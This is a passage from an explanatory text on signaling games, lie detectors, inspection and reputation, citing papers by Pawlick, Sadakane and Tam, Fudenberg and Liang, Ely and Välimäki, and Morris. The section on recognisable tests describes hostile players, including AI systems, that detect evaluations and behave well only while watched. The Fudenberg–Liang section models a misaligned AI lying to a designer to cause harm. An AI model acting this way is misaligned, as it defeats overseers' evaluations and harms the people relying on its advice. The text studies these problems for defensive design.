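Paying a firm to reveal its type becomes harder as the future becomes more important. If the second year mattered four times as much as the first, the buyer would have to pay 152 for the large contract. A low-productivity firm would then take it too, produce the 12 units at a cost of 144, and refuse to deal with the buyer again.

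The ranger's policy against poachers depends on a similar promise. If nobody believes a defender's promises, the defender has to give up more to get the same information, or do without it.

### Evidence the player does not control

Other evidence can help when moves reveal little. Suppose a detector raises an alarm for 80% of hostile visitors and 10% of benign ones, whatever they request. If one visitor in five is hostile and all the hostile visitors imitate benign ones, an alarm multiplies the odds that a visitor is hostile by 8, raising the probability from 1/5 to 2/3. Without an alarm, the probability falls to about 5%.

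The detector also changes how hostile visitors behave. If the defender blocked everyone who set off the alarm, an imitator would get 5 only one time in five, for an average of 1, and would do better by making a large request. But if no hostile visitors imitated, the defender would have no reason to act on the alarm. In equilibrium, one hostile visitor in six imitates. The defender trusts everyone who does not set off the alarm and a quarter of those who do.

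The detector raises the defender's average payoff from 0.2 to 0.7. If every hostile visitor had kept imitating, the payoff would have reached only 0.6, so the drop in imitation adds the other 0.1. False alarms lower the benign visitor's payoff from 3 to about 2.8. With a prior of 1/2, the detector cuts the share of hostile visitors who imitate from 1/3 to 1/24.

This deterrent depends on the detection rate. If the detector caught fewer than 60% of hostile visitors, an imitator's average payoff would stay above 2 even if every alarm led to a block. The defender would still learn something from the alarm, but it would not make hostile visitors imitate less when the prior is 1/5.

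Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018), in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, study a game with an imperfect lie detector. An informed player of type 0 or 1 announces a type, with no direct penalty for lying. The detector raises an alarm more often after a false announcement than after a true one. An observer then guesses the player's type, and the player gains if the guess is wrong.

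The types never separate in equilibrium, because the informed player always wants the observer to guess wrong. If one type is much more common than the other, the types pool by making the same announcement, and the observer ignores the detector's alarm. When the types are closer to equally common, they pool only partially, unless the detector misses lies exactly as often as it raises false alarms.

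Detectors of similar quality can have very different effects on honesty. The three detectors below all have a gap of 60 percentage points between their two alarm rates. The results are for equally likely types and an observer who cares equally about both kinds of mistake.

| Alarm after a lie | Alarm after the truth | True announcements | Wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10% | 25% | 25% |
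| 80% | 20% | no fixed share | 20% |
| 90% | 30% | 75% | 25% |

Pawlick and colleagues prove that, with equal stakes, detectors that miss few lies encourage truthful announcements, while detectors that raise few false alarms encourage false announcements. But more truthful announcements do not make the observer better informed. With the first detector, the observer knows that most announcements are false and allows for this, so it makes no more mistakes than with the third. In their numerical examples, the observer does best when the detector's two error rates are equal, as in the second row.

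They also find, to their surprise, that a better detector sometimes benefits the deceiver. They study a network where some machines are decoys, known as honeypots, and an attacker tries to tell them from real ones. Suppose 70% of the machines are real. An attacker with no evidence attacks everything. With the third detector, it attacks only 75% of the real machines and 25% of the decoys. The attacker makes fewer mistakes, but some real machines now escape attack. The network's owner, who is the deceiver, therefore gains too if saving a real machine is worth more than about 1.3 times as much as luring an attacker into a decoy.

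All these results assume that both sides know the alarm rates and that hostile players cannot lower the detection rate by learning which cues set off the alarm.

### When inspection is worth its cost

Inspection may be accurate but expensive. Suppose the defender can pay 0.3 to learn for certain whether a visitor who makes an ordinary request is hostile, and then trust or block accordingly. If it thinks the visitor is hostile with probability *μ*, it gets

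- 1 − 4*μ* by trusting,
- 0 by blocking,
- 1 − *μ* − 0.3 by inspecting.

The defender does best to inspect if *μ* is between 10% and 70%, to trust if it is lower, and to block if it is higher. If inspection cost more than 0.75, it would never be worthwhile.

With a prior of 1/2, the defender inspects 60% of ordinary requests in equilibrium and trusts the rest. One hostile visitor in nine imitates a benign one, compared with one in three when the defender can't inspect. The defender's average payoff rises from 0 to 1/3, and benign visitors now always get a payoff of 3.

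This gain comes entirely from hostile visitors who no longer imitate. The information from the inspections adds nothing to it, because in equilibrium the defender thinks that a visitor who makes an ordinary request is hostile with probability 10%, and at that probability inspecting is worth exactly as much as trusting. If inspecting reduced the defender's payoff by half as much, the defender would still inspect 60% of ordinary requests, but only one hostile visitor in 19 would imitate.

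If fewer than 10% of visitors are hostile, inspection isn't worthwhile, even if every hostile visitor imitates a non-hostile one. So the defender trusts everyone, and hostile visitors know that nobody will check them.

At a prior of 1/2, a defender that could commit to inspecting slightly more than 60% of ordinary requests would do better still, averaging about 0.41, because no hostile visitor would imitate. Its inspectors would then never catch anyone, so it would have to resist saving money by inspecting less.

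Sadakane and Tam (2022) find the same pattern in a richer model in *Cheap talk and Lie detection*. The informed player knows a number and wants the observer to choose as high an action as possible, while the observer wants its action to match the number. The observer can pay to check whether a claim about the number is true. Lying and inspection occur in equilibrium only if the cost of inspection is low enough and the observer's initial expectation of the number isn't too high.

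If all numbers are equally likely, then in the equilibrium that is best for the observer, players with high numbers report them exactly. Players with low numbers copy those reports, and the observer inspects some of the reports. Players with numbers in between make a vague but true claim that the observer never inspects. As in the visitor example, the cost of inspection equals the value of what it reveals, so the observer gains only through deterrence.

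Sadakane and Tam find that the observer does better with an inspection that reveals only whether the claim is true than with one that reveals the number itself at the same cost. A player with a middling number who exaggerates and fails the simpler check looks like one of the low-number players who usually lie. If the check revealed the number, the observer would treat the player as middling anyway, so the player would lose nothing by exaggerating. A hostile visitor, by contrast, gives up the 2 from a large request when it imitates.

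### Tests that the player can recognise

A test is an inspection that the defender arranges in advance. Its value depends on whether a hostile player behaves as it would on a real occasion. Suppose benign players always pass a test, while 80% of hostile players fail it if they don't know it is a test. If the prior probability that a player is hostile is 20%, a pass lowers it to about 5%.

Now suppose nine in ten hostile players recognise the test and behave well until it is over. Hostile players then pass 92% of the time, so the likelihood ratio of a pass is close to 1, and a pass lowers the probability of hostility only to about 19%. If the same nine in ten recognise every test of this kind, no number of passes can bring the probability below about 18%. A failure still proves hostility, but failures are rare. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Testing Should Account for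 Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that the same problem can make evaluations of AI systems uninformative about how those systems will behave in use.

Random checks on real requests avoid much of this problem. A hostile visitor that doesn't know which requests the defender will inspect can't behave well only on those. It has to either give up imitation or risk being caught each time it misbehaves.

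### Acting without knowing the type

A defender can sometimes stop trying to identify the other player and instead choose an action that limits the damage from every type. The defender in the safes game does this by keeping both running totals at or below 1/4. Blocking all ordinary requests is a cruder way to limit the damage, and it turns away every benign visitor who makes one.

Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, study a less drastic approach for a user who wants advice from an AI system that may be aligned or misaligned. An aligned system acts to help the user, and a misaligned one acts to do as much harm as possible. The user, whom they call the designer, decides which patients should receive a risky treatment. The designer's payoff is 1 for treating a patient who needs it, −1 for treating one who doesn't, and 0 for treating nobody.

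The designer knows what share of patients need treatment, but not which ones. It chooses an attribute of the patients, such as a pattern in their heartbeats, and asks the AI how that attribute relates to the need for treatment. The designer then treats every group in which the AI reports that at least half the patients need it. A misaligned AI can lie, but only in ways that match the overall share, because the designer would detect any other lie.

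Suppose 30% of patients need treatment, and the designer chooses an attribute that only 10% of patients have. In the best case, all patients with the attribute need treatment and the AI reports this, so the designer gains 0.10 per patient in the population. In the worst case, none of them need it and the AI reports that they all do, so the designer loses 0.10. The AI can't persuade the designer to treat the other 90%, because it would have to report that at least half of them, or 45% of the population, need treatment, and the designer knows that only 30% do. The designer can therefore limit the harm by choosing a rare attribute, without learning anything about the AI.

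The limit is weaker when the share of patients who need treatment is closer to half. Suppose 40% of patients need treatment and the attribute divides the population into groups of 40% and 60%. A misaligned AI can report that two thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody in the smaller group does. This matches the overall 40%, so the designer treats the larger group. If in fact everyone in the smaller group needs treatment and nobody in the larger one does, the designer loses 0.60. To avoid this, the designer can choose an attribute that slightly fewer than 20% of patients have.

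The designer's best choice depends on the weight it gives to the worst case, which Fudenberg and Liang suggest can represent the probability that the AI is misaligned. If 40% of patients need treatment, the choices are:

| Weight on the worst case | Share of patients with the attribute | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1/3 | 40% | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | just under 20% | about 0.2 | about −0.2 |
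| More than 1/2 | no attribute | 0 | 0 |

If less than a third of patients need treatment, or more than two thirds, the middle option is best only when the weight is exactly 1/2. The designer moves straight from full trust to none as the weight passes 1/2, because every reduction in the worst loss reduces the best gain by the same amount. A partial limit still makes sense for a designer with a fixed tolerance for harm, such as a hospital that won't risk treating more than 10% of its patients wrongly.

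When patients fall into several known groups, the designer reduces the AI's information about some groups before others. Among groups where between a third and two thirds of patients need treatment, the designer starts with those where the share is furthest from half. Once the weight on the worst case passes 1/2, the designer no longer uses the AI for any group.

These choices compare a best case, in which the attribute happens to predict the need for treatment perfectly, with a worst case, in which the AI knows everything and uses that knowledge to do harm. A real attribute may be a poor predictor, which would make even an honest AI less useful than in the best case. However, the limit on harm holds for any lie that fits what the designer already knows, so the designer doesn't need to know how a misaligned AI behaves.

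### When honest players avoid the right action

Most of the measures above treat some behaviour as a sign of a hostile type. Honest players may then avoid that behaviour even when it is right. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) gives an example in which this destroys all the value of a relationship.

Mailath and Samuelson present a version that can describe a doctor who sees a new patient in each period. Half of patients need major treatment and half need minor treatment, but only the doctor can tell which. An honest doctor wants what the patient wants, while a bad one always chooses major treatment. Later patients see which treatments the doctor has given, but not whether they were right. Suppose the right treatment is worth 1 to both doctor and patient, the wrong one costs both 2, and a patient who stays away gets 0. The argument then unravels as follows:

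1. Even if honest doctors always choose correctly, patients stay away when the probability that the doctor is bad is above 2/3.
2. Major treatment at least doubles the odds that the doctor is bad, because bad doctors always choose it and honest ones choose it at most half the time. If the probability is already above 1/2, one more major treatment pushes it above 2/3 and ends the doctor's career.
3. An honest doctor in this position gives minor treatment to a patient who needs major treatment. This costs 2 now, but it proves that the doctor is honest and brings in patients from then on. It is worthwhile if the doctor values the next period's payoff at more than three quarters of the current one.
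4. Patients foresee this and stay away whenever the probability is above 1/2.
5. The same reasoning then lowers the limit from 1/2 to 1/3, then to 1/5, 1/9 and so on.

In the end, no patient visits a doctor who might be bad, however small the probability. This assumes that patients always visit a doctor they know to be honest. An honest doctor who cared less about the future would keep some patients, because he or she would not face the temptation in step 3.

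*When is Reputation Bad?* identifies two main conditions for this kind of collapse. The short-lived players must be free to stay away, and every action that would make them want to take part must carry some risk of looking like the work of a bad type. Ely and Välimäki show that the loss can be avoided when both sides have long-run aims. A patient who expects to return, unlike one who visits once, has a reason to accept some risk now to learn about the doctor.

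*Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) shows that advice can lose its value in a similar way. Suppose an investor consults an adviser twice about risky assets. The adviser may be honest and want the investor to make the best choice, or biased and always want the investor to buy more, perhaps to get rid of unsold stock. The adviser's private information about each asset is right 90% of the time, and the investor later learns how the asset performed.

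In the second consultation, an honest adviser no longer has a reason to protect their reputation and reports truthfully, while a biased one always recommends the asset. After a recommendation, an investor who is 80% sure that the adviser is honest puts the probability that the asset is good at 0.77, compared with 0.63 for an investor who is only 50% sure. An honest adviser with useful information therefore wants to keep a good reputation, even if only to help the investor next time.

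This gives honest advisers a reason to lie in the first consultation. Biased advisers recommend assets more often than honest ones do, so a recommendation damages the adviser's reputation even if the asset turns out well. An honest adviser who cares enough about the second consultation will advise against a good asset. If this concern is strong enough, first-round advice carries no information in any equilibrium. A stronger wish to stand out helps the types separate in Spence's model, because the signal is harder for the imitator to send, but here a biased adviser can advise against an asset as easily as an honest one can.

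Morris identifies three effects of letting the investor learn from the first round of advice. Biased advisers become more careful, and the investor learns something about the adviser's type, but honest advisers may withhold what they know. Any of these effects can outweigh the others. When the loss of honest advice is the largest effect, the investor would do better to promise not to hold the first recommendation against the adviser, much as the buyer did better to promise not to use what it learned about the firm.
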